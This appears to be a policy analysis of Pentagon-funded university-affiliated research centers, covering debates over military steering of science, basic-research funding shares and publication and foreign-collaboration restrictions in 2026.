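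A list of inventions cannot include what nobody looked for. Oreskes gives the example of marine biology, which the Navy had little reason to fund. Even so, *Exploring the Depths of Scientific Patronage*, a review of Oreskes's book in Issues in Science and Technology, describes the relationship in the book as a "fruitful partnership". Both judgements can be true, because a field can do very well overall while one part of it gets little funding.

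Some cases fit either position. The historian Benjamin Wilson has argued that in the early 1960s the hope of shooting down missiles with lasers gave rise to nonlinear optics, the study of how intense light behaves in materials. Kevles's side would count the new field as a gain, while Leslie's would point out that a weapons problem determined which new field physicists developed.

### Separate laboratories protect the campus

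One position is that universities should do military work even though it changes science, as long as they keep it in separate laboratories. Some research has to stay secret or exclude foreign citizens, and the country needs people who can do it. Few Americans would say that universities were wrong to work on radar or the atomic bomb during the Second World War. But secrecy damages academic departments, where students need to publish and colleagues need to talk. A laboratory with its own staff, buildings and contracts can work under these restrictions without imposing them on the departments.

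The Department of Defense describes its centers in much this way. In slides that Fuller showed the National Academies in 2022, it stressed that a UARC "is not the university or college" but an independent nonprofit affiliated with one. A UARC does not focus on basic research or workforce training, and it often has its own full-time researchers, some of whom may work alongside the military sponsor.

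Carnegie Mellon University has adopted the same idea as policy. Under its 1988 rules, which Widder and colleagues describe, researchers must normally be free to publish, whoever funds their work. Restricted military work belongs in "semi-autonomous units", and academic departments may take it on only by exception. The policy matters because the university gets 42% of its research money from the Department.

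During the Vietnam War, students at MIT, Stanford, Wisconsin, Berkeley and elsewhere protested against military research, and many universities ended classified work on campus. Keeping military research in a laboratory separate from the academic departments has also let universities maintain their relationship with the military without having the same dispute every year.

This is the most practical of the four positions, and it depends on how separate the laboratories are. The large Navy laboratories, which have their own professional staff, are fairly separate. Howard University's center is not, because the Air Force meant it to build up research on campus, which it cannot do in isolation. The consortia at Howard and Stevens raise the same difficulty because they spread the work to researchers at other universities.

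In Wilson's account, the founders of nonlinear optics moved easily between secret work for defence contractors and open research at elite universities. They kept the documents separate but pursued the same interests and problems in both places.

Universities also have to decide which military projects count as weapons research. In a debate about the ethics of military funding, Carnegie Mellon's computer scientists distinguished weapons research from other military research. Widder and colleagues point out that Crusher, an autonomous tactical vehicle, counted as other military research because the university itself had not mounted any weapons on it.

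Even a laboratory completely separate from the academic departments would satisfy only some critics. The separation would keep secret research out of the departments, but a professor who thinks universities should not develop weapons at all would object to the laboratory just as much, wherever it was located.

### The Department gets too little, or guards it too loosely

The last position has had the most official attention in 2026. Its supporters include defence analysts, technology investors and some Pentagon officials. They make two complaints, one about value and one about security, and the remedies are not very compatible.

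The complaint about value is that some laboratories are probably doing work that the military could buy from companies. On this view, the Department should pay for research only when it cannot get the result elsewhere. Companies with private investors now develop a great deal of military technology, especially in AI and autonomous systems. But UARCs receive most of their work without competition, so the Department sees no rival bids that would reveal when a company could do it better.

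In its 2026 report card, the Ronald Reagan Institute grades what it calls the national security innovation base, meaning the laboratories, universities, companies and investors behind military technology. Public laboratories and universities receive a C-minus overall, and a D-plus for protecting research and for producing advances that others can scale up. The Institute wants Congress to order a review of the military's own laboratories, the UARCs and the FFRDCs. The Pentagon's Science, Technology, and Innovation Board would start from a blank slate, identify the work that only government can do and private investors neglect, and say which activities to merge, restructure or move to commercial or hybrid models.

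Eric Snelgrove, who contributed to the report card, explained in Defense One's *Defense Business Brief* that the review would look for laboratory work that duplicates or competes with industry. He expected some work to pass easily, since private investors are unlikely to pay for a 20-year project and the military will always need independent experts and testing. Laboratories could also help companies more directly, for example by letting them use hypersonic wind tunnels.

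The Institute's proposed test would hold the Department to its own 2022 slides, which described UARC capabilities as ones that neither government nor private sources can provide "as effectively and efficiently". An audit would check whether that is still true. The sponsors' five-year reviews are poorly suited to checking it, at least if they all rely on customer surveys as the Navy's does at Penn State. Centers that work on AI and autonomy would probably face the hardest questions. By the Institute's count, 82% of venture investment in defence technology in 2025 went to AI and related companies, whereas venture investors probably have little interest in taking over Alaska's work on detecting nuclear explosions.

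Several of the Institute's advisers could gain if work moved from laboratories to companies, including a co-founder of the weapons company Anduril, a senior counselor at the software company Palantir and several venture investors. A senior vice president of the Association of American Universities also sits on the board. The possible savings from the UARCs are modest. The Institute reports that fifteen leading defence technology companies received $3.7 billion from the Pentagon in fiscal 2024, more than twice the $1.58 billion in research money that the federal survey shows for all fifteen UARCs. The two figures come from different kinds of accounts, but the gap is too wide for that difference to explain.

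#### The Defense Research Enterprise Review

The Pentagon was by then running its own review. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it in a memo of 9 January 2026 and gave Jewell's office 90 days, according to GovCIO's *Pentagon Lab Review Targets Bureaucratic Barriers to Military Tech*. The Department published the resulting 68-page Defense Research Enterprise Review on 24 June (Bennet, 2026, *OUSW(R&E) Publishes Findings, Recommendations on DOW R&D Reform*).

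Jewell's team counted almost 90 laboratories and centers. It collected more than 200 responses to a request for data, consulted outside experts and visited 30 sites, including a third of the UARCs, which would be five.

The reviewers found the system "fundamentally sound" but too slow given how fast commercial technology moves. In a passage that Defense News quotes, they wrote that the evidence did not support consolidating or eliminating institutions, because most of the overlap between them was "driven by mission need". They wanted instead to change how authority, money and decisions move through the system.

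They were much harsher about what happens to research once it is finished. They wrote that the Department's ability to turn it into equipment is "severely degraded by structural and cultural barriers". Different offices control different stages of the work, and funding for one stage doesn't lead to funding for the next. The Department also does little to advertise its inventions. A startup that wants to develop one can run out of money before the paperwork is complete.

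The reviewers also described a system in poor physical shape, with laboratory buildings averaging more than 45 years old. The government laboratories to which Congress has given extra hiring and management powers had lost about 14% of their staff, partly because of a hiring freeze, a resignation program and a government shutdown. The reviewers called much of that loss "indiscriminate". The same administration's effort to save money had reduced what the Department got for its spending.

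The Review has 14 recommendations, in three groups: infrastructure, workforce and efficiency. The first two concern buildings, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon review asks Congress to fence off $5B over 5 years*. Congress would create a construction fund for laboratories that the armed services could not raid for barracks repairs or childcare. It would provide just under $5 billion over five years, starting at $650 million. Congress would also raise the limit on small construction projects, which escape much of the usual approval process, from $9 million to $20 million. Other recommendations include:

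- a searchable list of specialised facilities across the whole system, and another of the Department's inventions
- AI tools to speed up security clearances
- authority for the Pentagon's research office to certify science and technology budgets, which would need an act of Congress
- more commercial use of facilities with spare capacity, as Aerospace America reported

The Department had not started on any of the recommendations when the Review came out. Jewell said soon afterwards that teams were working on each one, and the office promised an implementation plan.

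The Review's conclusion about overlap deserves some caution. The office that wrote the Review also supervises the UARCs and approves their fields, so it was partly judging its own decisions. The reviewers also complained that laboratories give the same work different names. One institution may report "Human-Machine Teaming" where another reports "AI Agent Development", and the titles alone do not show how similar the projects are. This makes duplication hard to find, which may be partly why the Review found little of it.

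The Review and the Reagan Institute also seem to have asked different questions. The Review's conclusion is about overlap among the Department's own institutions, while the Institute worries about overlap with companies. Five laboratories might have excellent reasons to work on drone software separately and still all lag behind a private firm. The Review settles little about the UARCs in particular, since its costliest proposals and its staffing figures mostly concern the government's own laboratories.

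An earlier official study did not measure value either. In 2017 the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers, recommended giving the laboratories more managerial independence and a bigger role in deciding what the military buys, but, as Thomas (2017) noted, it did not assess the quality or quantity of their research. The claim that the Department gets too little is plausible, particularly about the slow handover to users, but these reviews do not estimate what a dollar spent at a UARC produces.

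#### The complaint about security

Supporters of tighter control argue that an adversary who can read or copy American research gets the benefit without paying for it. The Reagan Institute cites a House committee that found about 150 risky academic partnerships through which American public money had advanced Chinese military research. Peck (2026) reports in *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* that the Pentagon ordered 30 universities in October 2026 to review their foreign ties or risk losing federal funding.

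The two complaints call for opposite changes. To get more value, the Department would show its inventions to more companies, let outsiders into its laboratories and hand over technology faster. To get more security, it would share less and take longer to check its partners. The Review calls for both, and points to China as a rival that joins civilian and military research on a huge scale. The demand for security also conflicts with the case for enlargement. If useful discoveries come from unexpected places, cutting off collaborators will prevent some of them, and nobody will be able to say afterwards which ones.

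### Where the positions part

Most of the disagreement comes down to five questions.

1. **How far do the centers reach into basic research?** If they do very little of it, the Pentagon's claim that a UARC is a separate engineering organisation is believable, and any steering of basic science has to come mainly through grants. If they do a lot, the historians' argument applies to the centers directly.
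2. **Can researchers publish the results?** People who defend separate laboratories expect restrictions to stay inside them. The complaint about loose security implies that restrictions should spread, and university lobbyists fear that they will.
3. **Who decides on campus?** Separation protects a university only if the university can refuse work, set conditions and enforce them. A university that has come to rely on a center's income may find refusal difficult.
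4. **Did military money change the direction of science?** Both sides agree that favoured topics grew. They disagree about whether other topics shrank, and about what would have paid for science if the military had not.
5. **Did it change the direction of artificial intelligence?** The steering argument is strongest where one patron dominates. The Department was an early and important patron of AI, but companies now spend enormous sums on it, so researchers have somewhere else to go.

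## How far the centers reach into basic research

Federal statistics allow a partial check on the Department of Defense's claim that a UARC is a separate engineering organisation, but the figures vary so much from year to year that no single year's figure is reliable.

### The published split

The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics divides each center's federal money into basic research, applied research and development. In fiscal 2024 the centers received 8% of their federal money for basic research, 17% for applied research and 75% for development. A year earlier the basic research share was 42%. The table below gives the basic research share for every year on record, starting with fiscal 2021. Its last two columns give the applied research and development shares for 2024. All figures are percentages of money from all federal agencies.

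| Center | Basic 2021 | Basic 2022 | Basic 2023 | Basic 2024 | Applied 2024 | Development 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johns Hopkins | 30 | 25 | 46 | 4 | 9 | 86 |
| Utah State | 5 | 6 | 7 | 1 | 13 | 85 |
| Penn State | 29 | 34 | 22 | 19 | 4 | 77 |
| Southern California | 29 | 62 | 38 | 0 | 68 | 32 |
| Texas at Austin | 26 | 36 | 12 | 1 | 55 | 44 |
| Georgia Tech | 25 | 36 | 6 | 12 | 24 | 63 |
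| Maryland | 58 | 55 | 90 | 1 | 73 | 26 |
| Nebraska | 49 | 39 | 43 | 0 | 45 | 55 |
| Howard | – | – | under 1 | 5 | 17 | 79 |
| MIT | 63 | 46 | 67 | 62 | 9 | 29 |
| Stevens | 8 | 16 | 57 | 52 | 13 | 36 |
| Hawaii | 51 | 92 | 24 | 0 | 81 | 19 |
| Washington | 58 | 67 | 17 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Alaska | 77 | 100 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Santa Barbara | 88 | 54 | 99 | 95 | 5 | 0 |
| **All centers** | **36** | **33** | **42** | **8** | **17** | **75** |

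Maryland's intelligence laboratory reported 90% basic research one year and 1% the next. Five other centers reported none in 2024, after reporting some in each of the three years before. It is much more likely that officials changed how they labelled the work than that the work itself changed so much.

Defence agencies have some discretion in how they classify research. NSF's instructions tell them to follow the budget categories and count everything from 6.3 to 6.6 as development, but an official who cannot assign a project precisely may use "best judgment". The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics notes that staff turnover brought in many new respondents for the 2024 figures and that some may have interpreted the instructions differently, though it expected only minor effects. It also warns against building trends from separate editions of the survey, but each edition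 splits the centers' money for only one year, so there is no revised series to use instead.

Johns Hopkins accounts for much of the swing. In 2023 its laboratory received $443.6 million from NASA and reported $442.3 million of basic research. The two amounts were also nearly equal in 2021. In 2024 NASA's funding fell only slightly, to $424.3 million, but reported basic research fell to $57.3 million while development rose by $670 million. Officials most likely stopped counting spacecraft as basic research. Either label is defensible, because a planetary probe serves pure science but building it is engineering.

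### How much of the basic research is military

The survey breaks down each center's money by type of research and, separately, by agency, but not by both together, so it does not show exactly how much basic research the Department of Defense paid for. The two breakdowns do limit the possible amount. In 2023 MIT's soldier institute received $29.1 million from Defense and about $0.6 million from other agencies, and $19.9 million of the total was for basic research. Even if all the money from other agencies went to basic research, at least $19.3 million of the Defense money did too, which is about two-thirds of it.

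The same calculation for Johns Hopkins gives a minimum of zero. In all four years, civilian agencies gave the laboratory more money than it received for basic research, so they could have paid for all of it. In the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics figures for 2024, the amount for basic research at Utah State and Texas equals NASA's contribution to the nearest thousand dollars, and at Howard it equals the Department of Energy's. Defense agencies probably reported no basic research at those three centers.

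Adding up these limits gives a range for the group. At least $100 million, or 11%, of the Department's money for the centers went to basic research in 2023. The maximum that year was $148 million, or 16%, if NASA paid for all the basic research at Johns Hopkins. In 2024 the maximum was $134 million, or 8.5%. The Department's 6.1 account was $2.68 billion in fiscal 2025, so the centers probably receive about 5% of it or less.

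Errors in the survey mostly make the basic share look too high. In the 2023 data, $10.9 million from the Department of Agriculture is listed under Maryland's intelligence laboratory and $20.4 million under Penn State's undersea one, but that money almost certainly went to the universities' agricultural scientists. Defense grants to ordinary professors may also be wrongly counted under the centers. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics credits MIT's soldier institute with $150 million from Defense in 2022, about twenty times what GAO reported for 2017. Counting the 6.7 work that the survey omits would also raise the development share.

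The centers do quite different work, though they share a legal category. Utah State never reported more than 7% basic research, while MIT and Santa Barbara never reported less than 46%.

### Professors in Cambridge, engineers in Laurel

The Army set up MIT's institute on terms unusually close to those of a grant. SSTI, a nonprofit that follows technology policy, described the terms before MIT won the competition in 2002. The Army Research Office, which also funds individual professors, would choose one university and pay it an estimated $50 million over five years. Task orders might add $20 million, and the contract ceiling was $125 million. The contract would cover the university's costs but pay no fee, whereas UARC contracts typically pay costs plus a fixed fee, according to the Department of Defense's 2013 guide.

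The institute's basic research also had its own line in the Army's budget. The U.S. Army's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2017) lists $5.3 million for it in fiscal 2016 and about $6 million a year planned after that. The 2015 edition shows a cut from $10.9 million in 2014 to $6.7 million in 2015. GAO put the institute's total Defense funding at $7.9 million in 2016, so the basic research line supplied about two-thirds of it. The survey implies the same proportion for 2023 from entirely different records, which makes the MIT figures more believable than most of the others.

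The institute is in Cambridge, next to MIT's main campus, and MIT professors lead its projects. They keep their posts in departments such as chemistry, physics and materials science, and their doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers do much of the laboratory work. The results appear mainly as journal papers and theses, like other academic research.

The Army still sets the theme of the institute's research. The Army's 2012 edition describes the institute's purpose as materials research for protecting soldiers, and the competencies approved by 2013 included prototyping and testing soldier equipment as well as "long term, comprehensive, basic and applied research". A chemist there can study how a new fibre forms without designing a uniform, but would struggle to justify a project with no conceivable use to a soldier.

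The Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins organizes its work around military systems. Its approved competencies in 2013 included evaluating ballistic missiles, keeping submarines from being detected, and designing and testing guided missiles. The laboratory employs thousands of people full time, including engineers who can carry out a Navy program without professors or students. The engineers mainly produce tests, prototypes, analyses and advice for the sponsor, although they also publish papers. The laboratory is in Laurel, between Baltimore and Washington, well away from the university's main campus.

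Utah State's Space Dynamics Laboratory is much smaller than the Johns Hopkins laboratory but resembles it. Its first listed competency in 2013 was "engineering and development work" on sensors for spacecraft, followed by collecting and analysing data from sensor experiments. It also has its own professional staff. Unlike the Johns Hopkins laboratory, it is close to its university's campus, so a center does not have to be far from campus to be an engineering organisation.

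Neither GAO nor the survey counts students, theses or papers at any of the three. The University of Texas at Austin has published some numbers for its own Navy laboratory, which also relies on career staff. *UT's Lab that Engineers the Hidden Technologies Behind National Security* (Irving, 2026) reports more than 600 researchers and 300 support staff. The laboratory has trained more than 4,000 students over eight decades, or about 50 a year. That is a useful number of young engineers but small beside a permanent staff of 900, and the laboratory could probably operate without students, whereas MIT's institute could not.

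Some centers have basic researchers, but the sole-source contract does not pay for most of their science. According to the 2013 guide, the competencies of Washington's laboratory include fundamental research on ocean physics, which competitive grants fund almost entirely. A scientist there who studies how sound travels through Arctic water may therefore rely on the same kind of award as any professor. Hawaii's competencies included astronomy, using the university's existing facilities, and optics for tracking satellites.

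### How a center can influence the rest of its university

The Navy wanted access to the whole university when it needed it, so its contracts with the laboratories at Johns Hopkins, Penn State, Texas and Washington include a general competency that lets each laboratory combine its own skills with the "complementary capabilities" of the university's other divisions.

Leaders at MIT's institute and at Carnegie Mellon's FFRDC told GAO that their defence projects had benefited from university experts in fields such as dark matter physics and AI. Advising on a detector for a few weeks does not change a physicist's field. But a professor who pays three doctoral students from a center's contract for five years has to find them thesis topics that the contract will support, and this can change what a department studies. Supporting students this way is normal at MIT's institute but probably uncommon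 at the Johns Hopkins laboratory.

Joint appointments work in much the same way. At MIT the researchers already belong to departments, so they need no special arrangement. At the large laboratories, an engineer who also teaches can bring students problems from military programs and may supervise their theses. No public source gives the number of people who hold both kinds of post.

The Texas figure of 4,000 students has a similar weakness, because it combines every kind of student work. A student who spends a summer testing sonar software learns a trade and perhaps gets a job. Steering is a much greater concern for a student who writes a doctoral thesis on sonar, because that student spends several years on the Navy's subject and may go on to teach it.

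Buildings and equipment are a less visible link between the centers and basic research. GAO found that most of the centers it examined were on property that their universities owned or leased, and officials said the Department helped pay for the use and repair of the buildings through its contracts. An expensive microscope bought for research on soldiers' equipment may sometimes be idle, and a biologist could use it then. That would add to the university's science more than displace it, although foreign doctoral students who cannot enter a secure building could not use the equipment inside.

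Centers can also start their own projects, and GAO reports that the Department gives some of them limited money for this. Engineers at Johns Hopkins began working on naval defence technologies on their own initiative because adversaries were developing similar ones. The Navy funded the work only after the laboratory had found a way to reduce a risk to the fleet. In this case, the influence ran from the university laboratory to the Navy.

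Any of this money that a center passed to professors would act as a seed grant. A department might get $50,000 for a trial project, then build a research group around the larger contract that followed. Such grants could affect a field out of proportion to their size, but in GAO's example the money stayed within the laboratory, and no published account shows how much seed money reaches departments.

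Hiring seems to help the laboratories more than it changes the departments. Officials told GAO that the centers cannot match the highest private salaries, so they attract scientists partly with the chance to work for a prestigious university. The university's name therefore helps the military recruit. A department might also appoint a professor because a center could pay for the new laboratory, which would steer the department more directly. This is plausible at MIT or Santa Barbara, but nobody appears to have measured it.

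### Whether the separation holds

The funding mostly supports the claim that the centers are separate engineering laboratories. Johns Hopkins and Utah State received two-thirds of the Department's money for the centers in fiscal 2024, and at least 93% of the money at Johns Hopkins and at least 98% at Utah State went to applied research or development. Citing the $1.58 billion total as military spending on academic science therefore badly overstates that spending.

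The claim does not hold at MIT and Santa Barbara, where the Army built the centers around professors. These two centers together received about 6% of the Department's money for the centers in 2023. Their effect on academic science is probably much larger than that share suggests, since money paid to a professor's research group changes a department more than money paid to an engineer in Laurel. Howard's center is a mixed case because its consortium is meant to build up research at nine universities, but hardly any of its money is for basic research.

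Even at MIT, it is hard to say how much the UARC itself matters. The Army Research Office could have given the same professors ordinary grants for similar work, and in 2013 one of its officials managed both the MIT and the Santa Barbara centers. The institute adds a shared theme, shared facilities and an expectation of continued funding, which probably make it easier for professors to stay in the field longer. But most of any steering would also happen under ordinary grants, so the evidence on grants matters more for basic science than the evidence on UARCs.

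### The missing data

The simplest improvement would be a table showing each agency's funding for each center by type of research. The statistics office may already have the data, since agencies fill in their own survey forms. The table would replace the limits calculated above with actual figures, though officials would still have to label projects consistently from year to year.

Papers and theses would give better evidence of how the money affects research. Researchers usually name their funders in a paper's acknowledgements, often with the contract number. Someone could collect the papers that cite a center's contract and count how many authors hold departmental posts. Comparing those professors' topics before and after they joined the center, and with those of similar colleagues who did not join, would show whether the center changed their research or paid for what they were already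 doing. The same would need to be done for theses, along with counting how many in each department relied on the center's money.

Universities could supply the rest from their personnel records: how many people hold joint appointments, and how many move between a center and a department each year. The Department should have some of this information too, since its 2013 guide makes primary sponsors responsible for collecting funding and staffing data each year. If only a handful of people at Johns Hopkins had moved in a decade, and few theses depended on the laboratory, the case for separation would be very strong. If a quarter of the doctoral students in an MIT department relied on the soldier institute, that would show the Army had a real say in what the department studied.

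## Whether the results can be published

Professors need to publish to get promoted, and doctoral students need at least a thesis that other people can read, but an engineer at Johns Hopkins who tests a missile for the Navy is not expected to publish. Since 1985 the government's policy has been to either classify university research or leave it unrestricted, but the policy covers only fundamental research. When a university works under a defence contract, a defence official decides whether the work qualifies as fundamental.

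### Directive 189

The policy grew out of a fear that the Soviet Union was acquiring American technology through open science. Officials and scientists had argued about this since a 1976 Defense Science Board report, according to *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, a 1985 editorial in Physics Today. In 1982 the Department of Defense and the National Science Foundation sponsored a National Academy of Sciences study of the problem, chaired by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell. Corson's group concluded that a significant amount of technology had reached the Soviet Union, but universities and open publication had contributed little of it.

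President Reagan's administration made that conclusion policy in 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189, the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. Under the directive, the results of fundamental research stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the agency must classify the work, and it must decide whether to do so before it awards the money. Agencies may not restrict how researchers conduct or report unclassified fundamental research, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

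To classify a project, the agency has to find researchers with security clearances and a secure place for them to work, and few academic departments have either. An official with a vague worry about a paper therefore has to consider whether the worry justifies the effort. Without the directive, the official could ask the professor to hold the paper back instead.

The Physics Today editorialist called the directive a milestone. A writer in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists was more suspicious. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy* points to a loophole in the directive and in the accompanying memo to the Cabinet. The loophole is probably the exception for statutes, since export controls rest on statutes and can restrict unclassified information.

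Later officials have mostly repeated the policy. Restrictions on unclassified research increased after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and in June 2008 John Young, the under secretary in charge of acquisition, told defence agencies to stop imposing them on fundamental research. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), which followed government secrecy, reported the order in *DoD Renounces Security Restrictions on Unclassified Research*. *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted*, from the Association of American Universities (AAU), shows that the memo's subject line was "Contracted Fundamental Research", so the trouble was presumably with contracts more than grants. Young's successor, Ashton Carter, sent a nearly identical memo in 2010, calling classification "the only appropriate mechanism" for control. FAS could not see why a second memo was needed, but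 the most likely reason is that some contracting officers had ignored the first.

The Department still cites the directive in the security rules it issued in March 2026. Any president could withdraw the directive, however, because it is not a statute.

The directive's definition of fundamental research is a bigger weakness. Work may stop counting as fundamental once a sponsor restricts it, so an official can often avoid the directive by writing a publication limit into the contract.

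### Five ways to restrict a result

| Restriction | Trigger | Effect on the researcher | Who can lift it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | An authorised official decides that disclosure would damage national security | Only people with a clearance and a need to know may see the results | The agency that classified the work |
| Export controls | The information is on a control list and no exemption applies | Publishing it, or showing it to a foreign colleague, may require a licence | The State or Commerce Department |
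| Controlled unclassified information | A law or government-wide policy requires the agency to protect the information | Only authorised people may have it, on secure computers | The agency responsible for the information |
| Clause requiring approval before release | The contract contains the clause and none of its exceptions applies | Nothing about the project may leave the organisation without written permission | The contracting officer |
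| Limits on foreign staff | The sponsor writes them into the contract, or the project uses controlled information | Foreign students and employees cannot take part | The sponsor, or the licensing agency |

Export controls cause universities particular difficulty because showing information to someone can count as exporting it. If a professor in Ohio gives controlled missile data to a Chinese student in the same laboratory, the law treats it as an export to China, unless the student is a permanent resident of the United States. Most university research is exempt from these rules as fundamental research. The Council on Governmental Relations (COGR) represents research universities in dealings with federal agencies. In a handout, COGR (2001) interpreted the exemption broadly, to mean no restrictions on who participates, who has access or how the results spread.

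The exemption covers what the researchers discover but generally not what a sponsor gives them, so a company's controlled drawing stays controlled even if the professor is free to publish everything learned from it.

Under the State Department's arms-export rules, university research also loses the exemption for fundamental research once the researchers accept limits on publishing the results. A professor who lets a sponsor approve papers may then need a licence before a foreign student can continue on the project.

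Controlled unclassified information is material that agencies must protect even though it is not classified, such as technical data about a weapon. This seems to contradict Directive 189, which recognises no such middle category for fundamental research. The Department of Defense resolves the contradiction in its contracting rules, which state that fundamental research "by definition cannot involve any covered defense information", the Department's term for this kind of protected material. Most of the Department's 2026 changes to its cybersecurity clauses were nominal, according to JD Supra's *DoD Reorganizes Cybersecurity Clauses in Follow up to FAR ‘Overhaul’*. Contractors still need approved computer systems to handle the material. Large centers already have these systems, but an ordinary chemistry department has little reason to pay for them.

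The clause on approval before release is probably the restriction that center researchers meet most often in unclassified work. It is number 252.204-7000 in the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the Department's own contracting rules, under the title *Disclosure of Information* (2016). A contractor may not release any unclassified information about the contract, or about any related program, to anyone outside its own organisation. There are three exceptions:

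1. The contracting officer has approved the release in writing.
2. The information is already public.
3. The information comes from a project that the contracting officer has determined, in writing, to be fundamental research.

To use the third exception, the contracting office must also have negotiated the project's scope with the university and the researchers, and the project must involve no covered defense information. If nobody completes the paperwork, the restriction applies even to work that physicists would consider basic research. The Department did not change the clause to address fundamental research projects until 2013, five years after Young's memo (Department of Defense, 2013).

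A request for approval must describe the specific information, the medium and the purpose, and must reach the contracting officer at least 10 business days before the planned release. The officer has no deadline for replying.

Limits on foreign staff do not prevent publication, but they are hard to reconcile with COGR's reading of the export exemption. They can also leave professors in engineering departments that recruit many of their doctoral students from abroad without enough people to do the work. Classified projects can cause the same shortage, because the government normally grants clearances only to citizens.

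### The same physics under a grant and a task order

Suppose a mechanical engineering professor has a grant from the Office of Naval Research to study how bubbles collapse near a metal surface and what noise they make. Suppose also that Penn State's Applied Research Laboratory has a Navy task order to predict the bubble noise of a new torpedo propeller, which involves largely the same physics.

Before the grant starts, the Navy considers whether to classify the research and finds no reason to. It also checks the professor's foreign ties. The DFARS clause does not apply to the professor's award, which is a grant, but the laboratory's contract contains it. The laboratory could ask for a written finding that the task is fundamental research, but it would not get one, because the engineers need the propeller's exact shape, which is protected technical data.

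The professor then hires a doctoral student from India without needing a licence. The laboratory gives its task to American staff, because a foreign student would need a licence to see the drawings.

After a year, both teams discover that shallow grooves in the metal make the bubbles collapse more quietly. The professor posts the paper online that week, thanks the Navy in the acknowledgements and sends it to a journal. The student puts the result in a thesis. The engineer at the laboratory writes a report for the Navy office that ordered the work. If the engineer also wants to give a conference talk, the laboratory has to send the text to the contracting officer, who might approve a version about a generic propeller or might not answer before the conference.

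The professor's paper makes the finding about grooves public, so the engineer can now discuss it without permission. The shape of the torpedo's propeller, and how much quieter the grooves made it, stay restricted. Other scientists lose little in this example, because a professor happened to be working on the same question with funding that allowed publication. Otherwise, the finding could have stayed in a Navy report for years.

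The type of award affects publication more than where the researchers work. A professor who joins the propeller task from an academic department is also bound by the clause, because a contractor must include it in its subcontracts. Subcontractors must send their requests through the main contractor. In Howard's consortium, for example, a researcher at Tuskegee would have to go through Howard to reach the Air Force if the contract contained the clause. The clause can also apply to professors who work for a company on a DARPA contract.

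MIT's Institute for Soldier Nanotechnologies works under a UARC contract, but much of its research is basic and done by doctoral students, so a written finding that a project is fundamental research should be fairly easy to get. The students' papers and theses suggest that the Army seldom prevents publication.

Directive 189 does not cover development, which received three-quarters of the centers' federal money in fiscal 2024. At most 71% of the money at MIT's institute, and about 14% at Johns Hopkins, could have paid for fundamental research. The actual shares are probably lower, because sponsors can also restrict applied research. Development work does lead to papers, but the government normally has to approve them first.

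### Restricted work in separate units

A university department that accepts restrictions on publication can lose its exemption from export controls, and its students may not be able to submit their theses. Many universities therefore have a policy on restricted research, and some adopted theirs after disputes over classified work on campus.

Under a 1988 policy, Carnegie Mellon places restricted work in semi-autonomous units unless a department gets an exception. The university's Software Engineering Institute is an obvious place for such work. Widder and colleagues report that only two universities receive more money from the Department of Defense than Carnegie Mellon.

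A professor there who is offered a contract containing the DFARS clause can ask the sponsor to remove the clause or to declare the project fundamental research. If the sponsor refuses, the professor can pass the work to a semi-autonomous unit, apply for an exception or turn the money down. The policy helps the university's negotiators, who can tell a contracting officer that they have no authority to accept the clause.

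Carnegie Mellon's test for research in academic departments is whether researchers can publish the results, regardless of what the research is for. Widder and colleagues found an Army call inviting historically Black colleges to research laser sensing that could support "field artillery targeting". Carnegie Mellon's rule would allow a professor to do that work, provided the results were open.

How well the policy keeps restricted work out of the departments depends on how often the university grants exceptions, and there seems to be no public count of them.

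### Limits on collaborators in 2026

The Department's main security measures for universities in 2026 concerned whom researchers work with. A professor with a defence grant can still publish the results, even in a Chinese journal, but may not collaborate on the research with certain Chinese universities. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* lists the main tools that federal agencies use: disclosure rules, bans on some foreign recruitment programs, training, security programs at universities, and risk assessment. None of these restricts publication directly.

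Section 1286 of the defence act for fiscal 2019 led to a list of foreign institutions that the Department considers likely to misappropriate American research. The July 2026 edition has 130 institutions, most of them Chinese and a few Russian or Iranian. The defence acts for fiscal 2025 and 2026 barred the Department from paying universities to do fundamental research in collaboration with listed institutions. According to the AAU, Congress also required the Department to notify people it suspects of knowingly working with a listed institution and to give them a way to appeal.

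#### The January memo and the March matrix

In January 2026 Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, tightened the rules in a memo on fundamental research. The best account is in *The Week of Jan 12, 2026* (2026), a newsletter from the American Institute of Physics. Michael barred research funding for companies on a separate list of Chinese military companies, and for entities with a documented history of stealing patents or other intellectual property. The Department of War must now make yearly spot checks on every fundamental research award that already has security conditions, and on at least 25% of the others. *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research* (Department of War) adds that the Department will collect its risk reviews in one repository and look for ways to automate the vetting.

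A House committee had recommended versions of these policies in September 2025. Congress left the SAFE Research Act, a bill based on the committee's report, out of the annual defence act after higher education associations opposed it. Michael's memo put some of the same ideas into effect a few weeks later.

On 9 March the Department published a new edition of its decision matrix, the table that officials use to judge the foreign ties of researchers whose proposals they want to fund. *Department of War updates its research security decision matrix* (2026), by Hogan Lovells lawyers who advise universities, describes the main changes. The matrix now covers 13 lists of foreign organisations, up from four in the 2025 edition. The Department will not pay for fundamental research that involves collaborating with anyone on these lists or using their equipment. But it now looks back only five years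 at researchers' ties, instead of ten.

If a professor has published in the past five years with someone affiliated with a listed institution, the Department of War requires steps to reduce the risk before it makes an award. Suppose a chemist co-wrote a paper in 2023 with nine other people, one of them at the University of Science and Technology of China, which is on the Section 1286 list. Neither the old paper nor a new one needs anyone's approval, but the chemist's next proposal will need a mitigation plan, even if the two co-authors have never met. Under the Department's matrix, officials should not reject a proposal because of co-authorship alone. Hogan Lovells calls the focus on co-authors "a real challenge", because modern papers have so many authors and some contribute very little.

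Michigan State University's *Department of Defense (Department of War) Updated Risk Matrix for Fundamental Research* (2026) warns faculty about the change. A cautious professor may well decide it is simpler not to write papers with anyone in China. That would affect the scientific literature, even though no official had restricted a paper.

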